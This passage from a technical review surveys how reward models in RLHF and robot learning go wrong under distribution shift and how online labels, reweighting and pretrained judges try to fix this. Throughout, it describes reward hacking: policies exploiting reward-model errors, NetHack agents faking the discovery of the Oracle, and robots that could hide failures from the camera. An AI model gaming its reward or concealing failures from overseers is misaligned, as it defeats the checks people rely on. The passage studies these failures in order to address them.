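Earlier online methods of this type improved for a while and then collapsed. Keeping a version from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave up some of the possible improvement. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant to every signal. A constant of 0.05, for example, would raise A's signal from 0.30 to 0.35 and B's from −0.30 to −0.25. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

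One possible explanation is that making a bad response less likely does not determine which responses become more likely, and some of these may be worse. The constant makes training rely more on raising the probability of responses and less on lowering it. Fresh labels had not prevented the collapse, and the remedy changed how the policy learned from the reward model. A collapse during online training therefore does not by itself show that the reward model has become inaccurate.

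The best version of the method also chooses which responses to compare. It adds 100 small ensemble members to the reward model. Each member is the sum of a fixed network with random weights and a network that learns from the labels. Training on the labels makes the members' predictions more alike, but the random networks help keep them different on unfamiliar responses. For each of the 120 possible pairs among 16 responses, the program calculates how much the members differ in their predicted probability that one response beats the other. It sends the judge the pair on which they differ most.

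When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labelling it would have taught the reward model almost nothing. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing comparisons by disagreement, but the two methods differ in several ways, including the random fixed networks and the steady supply of responses from an improving policy. It is unclear which difference matters.

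With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method reached the same win rate over the initial model as offline training did with 200,000. Offline training here means collecting every comparison from the initial model, fitting the reward model, and then training the policy. The team saved the offline policy at regular intervals and kept the version that did best on test prompts, so late overoptimisation does not explain the gap. A variant that restarted training with fresh data every 25,600 labels also did much better than offline training.

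The team projects that a million labels would give the same result as a billion offline labels. This is much less certain, because it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The same simulated judge provided the labels and scored the final policies, so learning to exploit its flaws would count as improvement. The win rate also measures the policy rather than the reward model, so some of the reduction in labels may come from better policy training instead of more accurate rewards.

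### Moving a robot beyond its first data

A single round of labels cannot teach a behaviour that never appears in it. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used repeated rounds to lead robots gradually to behaviour that their initial policies almost never produced. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and a user selects the ones they like best. The policy learns to imitate all successful attempts in one mode and only the preferred ones in another. When it acts, it exaggerates the difference between the two modes, which can make it do better than the best attempt so far.

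Over three rounds of 50 attempts, a real robot arm moving a cube to a plate went from lifting it 10.7 cm to lifting it 19.8 cm. In another experiment, five rounds of 30 attempts reduced the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The robot still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. In simulation, the largest changes in behaviour lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

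The variety of the initial behaviour made a large difference. One policy learned from demonstrations in which a bowl was carried at heights between 12.5 and 17.5 cm, and another from demonstrations at heights between 14 and 16 cm. After several rounds, the first policy reached about 24 cm with a success rate above 85%, while the second reached only about 20 cm with a success rate of about 50%.

PrefPI has no reward model, so these results support collecting fresh judgements but don't show that learned rewards stay accurate. A rival method, FDPP, is more relevant because it trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. Rho and colleagues refitted FDPP's reward model in every round, because one trained only on the initial behaviour could become unreliable as the robot's behaviour changed. FDPP beat PrefPI on one of three tasks but did worse on the other two, making no meaningful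 progress on one of them. FDPP also did poorly in a separate test of task success, where the team suspected that 50 labelled attempts per round were too few to train an accurate reward model.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

A developer can also start with an imperfect hand-written reward and use labels only to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction g to the hand-written reward:

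repaired reward = hand-written reward + g.

In each round, they train a policy on the repaired reward, compare its trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, and refit g to all the comparisons so far. Two extra terms in the loss keep g small for pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly, and for the better trajectory in pairs that it ranks wrongly. Suppose the hand-written reward gives a bad trajectory 10 and a good one 6. Either raising the 6 or lowering the 10 could fix the ranking, but the extra terms favour lowering the 10.

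In the tomato-watering grid, for example, the reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes. Without the extra terms, the correction raised the reward for the reference policy's route, so the new policy copied that route and ignored other tomatoes. Lowering the reward for the exploit instead keeps the rest of the grid worth visiting.

The same grid also shows a problem that can arise when people compare only the current policy's own trajectories. The hand-written reward is high at a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. An alternative method compared trajectories that all led there. Those that passed more tomatoes on the way were preferred, so the reward rose along that route, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid. Comparisons with the reference policy avoided this. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the standard one, so behaving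 differently from the current policy seems to matter more than behaving well.

Hatgis-Kessell's team used four simulated environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had also studied: pandemic management, insulin dosing, traffic control and the tomato grid. A program supplied the labels. In every environment except traffic, the repair method significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round, and no alternative significantly outperformed it once labelling had begun.

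Learning the whole reward from online comparisons was much less stable, with performance rising and falling from round to round. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, the learned reward favoured standing on any tomato cell, so the agent stayed on one, although the true reward counts only the first visit. In every comparison up to then, the preferred trajectory had more visits to tomato cells, so both rewards fitted the data.

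Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated McKinney and colleagues' test by training new agents on the frozen, repaired rewards. The new agents reached nearly the best possible performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments. With much longer training, performance stayed the same in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually fell in the insulin task. The insulin agent adjusts a patient's blood glucose over thousands of steps, and the longer training gave it more time to find reward errors that had not appeared in the labelled trajectories. The team advises training new agents for no longer than the agents used during the repair.

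These relearning results are better than McKinney and colleagues', perhaps because the method trains a new policy in every round. A reward that misleads new agents is then likely to produce bad trajectories while people are still labelling. The hand-written reward also provides much correct information from the start. When the team replaced it with a randomly initialised network in the tomato grid, the method no longer came close to the best performance. The good relearning results may therefore not hold for reward models that learn everything from comparisons.

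### How long an error can go unlabelled

The policy can exploit an error in the reward model until the next round of labels. The table shows how much training took place between rounds in some of these experiments. The episode counts are calculated assuming that the reported batch sizes are in environment steps, as is usual.

| Experiment | Training between label rounds | New comparisons per round |
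|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 2 policy steps (2,048 responses) | 64 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 50,000 responses at first, 450,000 at the end | up to about 3,000 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000 policy steps | 1,000 |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, tomatoes | 1,000 episodes | 361 |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, traffic | about 27,000 episodes | 361 |

The figures for Ziegler and colleagues follow from their schedule, which collects labels quickly at first and more slowly later. After a fraction t of training, the schedule has collected a share 1 − (1 − t)² of the labels gathered during training. The first twentieth arrives within the first 2.5% of the 2 million training responses, and the last twentieth takes the final 22%. The reward model therefore goes longest without an update at the end, when the policy is likely to be furthest from its starting point.

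Both this schedule and that of Asghari and colleagues generate just over 30 responses per label. They differ mainly in how long the reward model stays fixed. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of a policy's responses, and each policy step multiplies its odds by 1.1. It then reaches 10% after about 49 steps and 50% after about 72. With 64 comparisons every two steps, judges will have seen almost 70 examples of the exploit by the time it reaches 10%. If labels are collected every 6,000 steps instead, the exploit can make up most of the policy's responses long before anyone sees it.

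A long interval does less harm if developers discard the exploiting policy afterwards. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the base policy worked well despite their 6,000-step interval, because the failed policy still supplied useful comparisons. However, training a policy again in every round takes more computing power. Frequent updates avoid this retraining, but people would have to return their judgements within minutes, whereas the simulated judge answers at once.

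### When fresh labels are not enough

Online labelling cannot correct mistakes that the labellers share. When Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels, the labellers still preferred copied summaries, and the team failed to notice because fast, continuous labelling made the labels harder to check. As a policy improves, its behaviour may also become too complex for people to judge. Asghari and colleagues expect this problem and suggest that an AI system could help the labellers, for instance by explaining why one response is better so that they can check the explanation.

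The loop can also leave gaps in the older data. New comparisons can concentrate on high-reward behaviour, as they did for McKinney and colleagues' simulated runner. Keeping the old comparisons prevents the reward model from losing what it learned from people's judgements of earlier behaviour, but it adds no information about states that the first agent passed through quickly or never reached. Developers could reserve some labels for the behaviour of earlier policies or of new agents trained on the current reward model.

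Labels are still expensive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used up to 6,241 comparisons per round in the pandemic task, and they simulated the labels because experts would have cost too much. The 6,241 comparisons came from pairing each of 79 trajectories of the current policy with each of 79 trajectories of the reference policy, so they covered only 79 examples of new behaviour.

Finally, the agent has to misbehave before people can judge the result. In the insulin task, the first policy saves money but harms the patient's health. The repair method learns this from trajectories in which simulated patients become ill or die. That is acceptable in a simulator, but with real patients the harm would occur before the correction. Seeking out uncertain behaviour could increase that harm and still teach the reward model little. Exploration bonuses helped little in the insulin task, and Hatgis-Kessell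 and colleagues suspect this is because many possible treatments are harmful and trying them shows little about what a good one looks like.

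## Can a reward model be adapted to new behaviour without new labels?

Human judgements are expensive, but a policy's probabilities and unlabelled responses are easy to obtain. Several methods use them to retrain the reward model as the policy moves away from the base policy.

How well a reward model can be adapted without new labels depends on why it is wrong. If nobody judged anything like the new responses, the old labels provide little information about them. But a reward model can also be wrong about responses that people did judge, because the network cannot fit all the comparisons at once and fits the most common ones best. In that case, the old labels contain information that the model has not used.

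### The best fit depends on the policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this compromise. Suppose, for example, that a language model gives short, medium and long answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and that the reward model can only add a fixed amount for each step up in length. The base policy gives short answers 50% of the time, medium ones 49.5% and long ones 0.5%. Nearly all comparisons between answers of different lengths are therefore between short and medium ones, and judges prefer the medium answer in 73% of these. With unlimited data, the best fit adds 0.94 per step, so the reward model gives long answers the highest reward.

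A policy trained on this reward model moves towards long answers. Suppose 1% of its answers are short, 49.5% are medium and 49.5% are long. Nearly all comparisons between its answers of different lengths would then be between medium and long ones, and the best fit to all comparisons between its answers would subtract 0.89 per step in length.

More data from the base policy would not help, because the fitted reward model would still approach the best fit for that policy rather than for the current one. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the policy's update direction is generally inconsistent too, so standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

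The argument holds only if the network cannot represent the true reward. If the reward model in the example could give each length its own score, unlimited comparisons from the base policy would determine all three scores, and one fit would suit both policies. No network represents human judgement exactly, but we cannot tell from the argument how much error this causes. The error is probably smaller for larger networks, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models lose accuracy more slowly.

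### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance weighting corrects this kind of error by counting some old comparisons more than others. The base policy π₀ produces the pair of responses A and B to a prompt x with probability π₀(A|x) × π₀(B|x), and the current policy π produces it with probability π(A|x) × π(B|x). The prompts are the same, and so are the judges' preferences for any given pair, so both cancel out of the ratio. The weight is therefore

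w = π(A|x)/π₀(A|x) × π(B|x)/π₀(B|x).

Multiplying each comparison's loss by a weight w makes the expected loss on the base policy's pairs equal the expected loss on the current policy's pairs. The weight is the probability of the two responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the base policy. To compute it, a developer only has to run both policies on the old responses.

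In the example, the ratios are 0.02 for short answers, 1 for medium and 99 for long. A comparison of short with medium gets a weight of 0.02, and a comparison of medium with long gets 99. With enough data, the weighted fit subtracts 0.89 per step, which is correct for the current policy.

But only about 50 of 10,000 comparisons are between medium and long answers. After weighting, these 50 have 96% of the total weight among comparisons of different lengths, so a few unusual judgements could change the result. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

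4WR + WL √((2/N) ln(2/δ)).

Here W is the largest weight, L is the largest possible loss on one comparison and N is the number of comparisons. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the reward model could fit random noise and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Both terms are proportional to W, so making W 10 times as large requires about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

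For language models, W can be astronomically large. If a policy is 50 nats from the base policy, the logarithm of the probability ratio averages 50 over its own responses, so a typical pair of them would have a weight of around e^100. (W can be as large as the square of the coverage coefficient, because each comparison involves two responses.)

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect correction may not lead to the best policy. In the example, the corrected reward model ranks short answers highest, so a policy that followed it far enough would move past medium answers and back to short ones. A reward model that is linear in length can never rank medium answers highest, whatever the weights.

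### Better policies from the same labels

Correcting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the method works in rounds. In each round of the language-model experiments, the policy generates 100,000 training responses, and the reward model is then retrained on the original comparisons with new weights. Each round also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the base policy, and resets the value network, which predicts the average reward the policy will get.

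The team first tried the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of only four hidden units, too few to fit the whole reward. With exact importance weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled. This is the clearest evidence for importance weighting itself, because the network was so small and the actions had so few dimensions.

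In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses and was used to evaluate the final policies. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that beat a reference response. Results come from single runs, except those for Pythia 1B summaries, which are averages over three runs.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Standard RL | Two rounds | Three rounds |
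|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Requests, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method beat standard training in every setting, by a wide margin on summaries and a small one on general requests. For summaries, standard training used as many responses as three rounds of the method, so extra policy training does not explain the gain. When GPT-4.1 Nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. For the smallest model, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

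### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The language-model experiments did not use the exact weights. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues replaced w with

(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001.

The power of 0.001 alone would turn a weight of e^100 into about 1.1. The fraction inside the brackets never exceeds 10, so the largest weight is 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A comparison with an exact weight of e^−100 still gets a weight of about 0.9. In the example with three lengths, the reward model would still add 0.94 per step, so the correction would have practically no effect.

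If the weights caused the gain, making them more unequal should change it in a regular way. The team tested this by raising the weights to different powers, in single runs of two rounds without the 0.9 and 0.1 terms. The win rate was 74.3% at a power of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard training. These results show no trend, even though a weight of e^100 becomes about 1.1 at the lowest power and about 20 at the highest.

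The ablation, which tests parts of the method separately, suggests that most of the gain comes from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. In another single run on summaries, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting the value network raised it only to 60.0%. Keeping the first reward model but measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy gave 67.5%. The full method gave 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so the change to the KL penalty accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in three rounds. Weakening the usual KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

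Retraining the reward model therefore accounts for 1.1 points if the fair comparison is with two rounds, and 4.2 if it is with three. Which comparison is fair is unclear because the paper does not give the length of the run with only the moved reference. In the main experiment on the same task, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a difference of 1.1 could easily be chance, and 4.2 is at most weak evidence that retraining helps.

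Even a real gain from retraining may not come from weighting the comparisons. A reward model retrained on the same comparisons with almost equal weights can still make somewhat different errors, for example because it sees the data in a different order. A policy that had begun to exploit the first model would then lose some of that advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles benefited similarly from members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Retraining with exactly equal weights would test this explanation, but Ackermann and colleagues report no such run. They also do not report how accurately the retrained language reward models rank the current policy's responses, which is what the weighting should improve.

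Retraining more often should bring the method closer to the theory, but it made the policies worse. The paper suggests that the cause may be the value network, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset. This explanation may be right, but it also means the experiments do not show the benefit of keeping the reward model close to the current policy.

### Labels from the policy's own agreement

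Importance weighting trains the reward model only on the old, labelled responses. Other methods also train it on new, unlabelled responses, and each needs some substitute for the missing labels.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) proposes reward learning on policy, which has two versions. One learns a representation of the new responses without labels. The other creates artificial comparisons from agreement among the policy's responses. In Ackermann and colleagues' implementation of the second version, the policy writes 10 responses to a prompt, and a language model groups those that imply one another. If the largest group has at least four responses, the program marks one of them as better than a response from another group.

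Agreement among responses can be a reasonable guide to quality when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, but not once a policy has learned to exploit the reward model. If 7 of 10 responses contain the same exploit, they may well form the largest group, and labels based on agreement would teach the reward model to prefer the exploit.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the version based on agreement with standard training in four settings, and it did worse in three of them. On summaries by Pythia 1B, its win rate averaged 57.1%, against 62.9% for standard training, and varied widely between runs. It did slightly better than standard training on general requests with the same model, at 23.6% against 21.3%. The comparison may understate what the method can do, because they found no public version of the program and wrote their own, and on summaries they trained it on fewer responses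 than the standard method.

### Spreading the scores

MetaRM, a meta-learning method that Dou, Liu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, trains a reward model using old human comparisons and unlabelled responses from the current policy. Each training step first changes the model's weights temporarily to spread out its scores for the new responses. It then calculates the loss on the old comparisons using the changed weights, and uses the result to update the original weights. The aim is a reward model that agrees with the human labels and can also distinguish between new responses. Dou and colleagues report that MetaRM improved the model's ability to distinguish between them over repeated rounds of RLHF.

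Better separation is useful because a policy's responses become more alike during training. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models are less accurate when both responses are good. But the spread of scores does not depend on which response is better. Suppose an exploit scores 3 and an honest answer scores 2. Raising the exploit to 5 or the honest answer to 6 would widen the gap from 1 to 3, but only the second change ranks the honest answer first. Only the old comparisons can push the scores in the right direction, and they may not include the exploit.

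### Making new responses look like old ones

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapt the reward model's internal features. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, the critic, which learns to distinguish judged responses from new ones. The rest of the network learns to produce features that the critic can't tell apart, while still predicting the human choices on the judged responses. If this succeeds, a rule learned from the judged responses can be applied to the new ones.

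The method minimises an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Wu and Choudhury state that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus K/2 times this distance, where K is the maximum rate at which the reward model's score can change. This bound cannot hold without some limit on how quickly the true preferences change. If judges preferred longer answers in the old data but shorter ones among nearly identical new answers, the distance would be tiny but the error on the new answers would be large.

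Matching the features can also pair good responses with bad ones. Suppose half of the old responses are good, but the policy has learned an exploit and only 10% of its new responses are good. If the old and new features match exactly, half of the new responses must have the features of good responses in the old data, and at least four fifths of that half are bad. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar problem in finding the odd one out in a list of foods. If the old lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the new lists contain vegetables with one fruit, the network could match fruit to vegetables and learn the rule "not fruit", which fails on the new lists.

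Most of their evidence concerns new kinds of text, not a policy that changes during training. Adaptation raised the accuracy of reward models trained on English comparisons from 62.1% to 66.1% on translated ones. In the food task, where guessing would score 20%, average accuracy on new categories rose from 31.8% to 55.9%, so the shortcut does not always prevent the method from working.

One small experiment applied DIAL during reinforcement learning. A Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters learned when to answer and when to refuse 227 borderline requests, such as how to kill a Python process. After every pass through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. Over three runs, policies trained this way improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than policies trained with a fixed reward model. The DIAL runs also lowered the learning rates during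 training, but Wu and Choudhury found that the same schedule did not help the standard method. A choice between answering and refusing leaves little room for unfamiliar behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about how DIAL would handle a policy that discovers a new exploit.

### Reading the policy's internal state

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which gives the reward model both the text of each response and the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes while processing that text. The hidden states may reveal something the text does not. When the team sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers, the hidden states had an average similarity of 0.67 among exploits and 0.75 among normal answers, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

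The reward model still has to be trained to use these hidden states. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model as if a judge had preferred the higher-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between the model's scores for responses to the same prompt. To save computation, training changes only the final scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states.

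With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. Training the scoring layer on the model's own rankings without the hidden states gave 31.8%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while training on the model's own rankings without hidden states lowered it to 66.9%. The hidden states seem to provide useful information, and training on self-generated labels without them can lower the win rate.

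It is less clear that R2M corrects errors caused by distribution shift. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy's hidden states, but the test used a fixed set of human comparisons rather than the trained policy's responses. The paper's theorem bounds the error by two terms, one for the quality of the model's features and one for distribution shift. R2M reduces the first term but doesn't change the second. If an exploit already has the highest score in its group, R2M labels it as the preferred response. The hidden states can then help only if the reward model has learned elsewhere that such states indicate a bad response.

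### When there are no old labels to reuse

A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the importance weights are always defined, though they may be too large to use. An agent trained from scratch may behave in ways that don't appear in the old comparisons at all, in which case there is no relevant data to reweight.

In the corridor of 20 rooms, the random agent's data typically reach no further than room 13 or 14, and every episode that stops early ends with action b. A skilled agent never chooses b, so these episodes get a weight of zero, which most likely leaves no data. If the new agent still chooses b 1% of the time, the weights are no longer zero, but only about 13% of its episodes end in the rooms that the data cover. The other 87% go further, and reweighting the old comparisons gives no information about the value of the remaining rooms.

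The methods that use unlabelled behaviour could at least include those rooms in the reward model's training. But agreement would favour whatever the agent does most often, and spreading the scores would separate the rooms without showing which is better. DIAL could match the last room to the first as easily as to any other. R2M would use the hidden states of a policy trained on the faulty reward. These methods can assign the right reward only if the new rooms resemble the old ones in the features that determine a room's value, and the unlabelled data cannot show whether they do.

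## Can a pretrained reward model judge states that no sampled policy visited?

Old comparisons contain no information about the last rooms of the corridor, but a reward model could use knowledge from other training data. Language models train on text about locked doors, treasure and traps. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, also train on pictures of them. Developers can build a reward model on such a network and still start the agent from random weights, so only the reward model starts with this broad knowledge.

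Pretraining could widen the region where the reward is reliable. Unlike the networks in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, a pretrained network has similar internal features for things with similar meanings, so a judgement about one door can carry over to a door that nobody judged. Pretraining also makes some reward functions much easier to learn than others. As with the restricted models in Zhan and colleagues' analysis, this helps only if the true reward is among the easier ones.

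A pretrained reward model can misjudge states that no sampled policy visited in two ways. First, the states may be unfamiliar to the model. Game screens and simulated robots may look unlike anything in the pretraining data, and an agent that starts with random movements reaches odd positions that few people photograph or describe. Second, the agent may find ordinary-looking states that score highly for the wrong reason, as when a robot picks up the wrong cup and the model scores it highly because it looks much like the right one.

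### A language model's preferences in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's knowledge to build a reward for NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of screens. The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and picked the better one or neither. The team fitted a small network to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, froze it and trained new agents on its output. The small network was not itself pretrained, and its only information about the game came from Llama 2's preferences between messages.

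Agents trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. In two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained only on the game's own reward never succeeded, while those trained only on the learned reward made significant progress. The team attributes this to Llama 2 favouring messages that suggest later progress, such as the one about the door, so the agent gets a reward long before its score changes.

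This experiment comes close to a relearning test, and it succeeded where Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari reward models failed. But the data made the test easier. The messages came from ten training runs of an existing agent, which trained on the game score for a billion steps. The team sampled the runs every 100 million steps, so the messages covered play from beginner to fairly skilled. The game also often prints familiar messages in new states. For example, a door on the fifth level opens with the same words as a door on the first. The experiment shows that a language model can replace human judges in such a game, but it is weaker evidence about how well a reward model judges states outside the sampled data.

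A hand-written rule may also have made the reward harder to exploit. The team set low rewards to zero and divided the others by N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. With β = 1, an agent that triggered the same message 1,000 times would earn a total of only about 7.5 times the first reward.

On the task of reaching the third level, where agents also received the game's reward, success rates rose with the size of the language model, from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions.

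In the hardest task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the game's reward and the learned reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then to stay near another monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle. The hand-written test for success counted this as finding the Oracle. Agents trained on the game's reward alone did not discover the trick. The flaw was in the test, but the learned reward contributed by making the agents capable enough to exploit it. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition.

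When the team reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference to the game score in the ordinary task. A small change in Llama 2's preferences can therefore have no noticeable effect in one task and completely change what the agent does in another.

Newer language models can still judge individual steps poorly. In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model judged whether each step in a text game about household tasks was correct, and it was right 47.0% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Training it on its own consistency and on the known outcomes of the agent's attempts, while adapting the difficulty of the tasks, raised this to 56.4%. A vision-language model that judged steps in computer use improved from 86.0% to 91.3%.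 The agents were pretrained too, so these results show how accurate the judges were, but not whether an agent could learn from scratch.

### Rewards from an image and a sentence

The reward model for NetHack still learned from sampled play. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used no judged behaviour in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward came from CLIP, whose two networks turn images and text into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. The reward in each state was the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current image and the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

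Simulated humanoids learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. They put their hands on their hips in 64% of trials and never managed to cross their arms or stand on one leg. The team suspects that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm positions from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet made balancing on one leg very hard or impossible.

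For each task, the researchers selected the saved agent with the highest predicted reward across four training runs, and one of them rated 100 of its trials. Selecting by predicted reward makes the test harder, because an agent that had learned to exploit the reward model would probably score highest. The researchers acknowledge that their rating procedure was basic and might be biased, and they leave open how well such rewards withstand stronger optimisation.

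The simulator's appearance made a large difference. For kneeling, the success rate was 36% with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures and 100% with a better camera angle as well. Agents failed to drive a car up a hill with the default line drawing, but succeeded every time in most settings once the team had added textures to the same task. For this kind of reward model, a state's appearance affects how unfamiliar it is, so even a state that every policy visits can be far from the pretraining data.

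The team also tried four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. Agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest always did. Yet the agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels, measured by EPIC distance, improved smoothly with size. A developer could not have predicted from that agreement alone at which size the agents would start to succeed.

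### Reward models for many robots

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on videos of over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The resulting reward model learned to predict progress in expert demonstrations and to compare pairs of videos. In some pairs, one attempt was better than the other. In others, one video showed a different task from the instruction, or the researchers had played part of a successful video backwards to imitate lost progress.

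Robometer's rankings of behaviour agreed with the true rankings 14% better on average than those of earlier reward models, on benchmarks and in six new scenes at three institutions. It was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. Robots trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, across several ways of using the reward model. These results suggest a reward model can be useful in scenes it was not trained on.

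Tests on other robots' failures are less encouraging. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three earlier reward models with people who had scored several policies' attempts at the same task. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three predicted rewards stayed high.

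Tian and colleagues blame a lack of real failures in the training data. They argue that playing a video of a success backwards cannot reproduce what happens when a robot makes a mistake. When they showed one of the models, a prompted GPT-5, example videos of failures, its rankings moved closer to people's.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, testing 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots controlled by learned policies. For each second of video in which the state of the task changed, they checked whether the judge correctly predicted an improvement or a setback, such as a dropped object. The table shows selected results. The first column of figures is the share of setbacks that the judge detected, and the second is the share of its predicted setbacks that were real. Macro-F1 combines both kinds of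 error for improvements and setbacks, and a perfect score is 1.

| Judge | Setbacks detected | Predicted setbacks that were real | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames | 35.5% | 32.6% | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24.4% | 73.6% | 0.553 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown two frames | 33.1% | 26.4% | 0.603 |
| VLAC-Cut (30 billion parameters) | 26.8% | 27.6% | 0.596 |
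| Robometer (4 billion) | 26.3% | 18.1% | 0.554 |
| RoboReward (4 billion) | 4.4% | 20.9% | 0.241 |

About nine in ten changes were improvements, so always predicting an improvement would give a Macro-F1 of about 0.47, which is higher than half of the specialised single-camera judges scored. General-purpose models detected drops fairly well but rarely detected when a robot put an object in the wrong place, probably because this looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

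The judges were much better at comparing whole attempts. For the best three, the attempt at a task with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for a random choice. This is enough for selecting good demonstrations, but an agent that starts from random weights also needs accurate rewards for partial progress, because it hardly ever completes the task at first.

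A common benchmark for these models does not reveal the weakness, because it measures whether predicted progress rises over time in videos of successful attempts. A program that ignored the video and output the elapsed time got a perfect score of 1.000. RoboReward scored 0.807 but detected very few setbacks. Training can also encourage a model to rely on elapsed time. Robometer's progress target for expert demonstrations is the fraction of the video that has passed, so its training also needs failures and reversed clips.

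The way the question is posed affects results for robots, as it did in NetHack. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Macro-F1 of 0.528 on shuffled frames, 0.564 on frames in order and 0.621 when it compared two frames at a time. Another benchmark, RoboRMBench, tests whether rewards stay the same when the instruction is paraphrased. When no camera showed the task, most judges that compared two frames still predicted progress, and no model had a way to report that the images showed too little. An agent could exploit this by hiding its failures from the camera, much like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

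### Training against a judge that passes its tests

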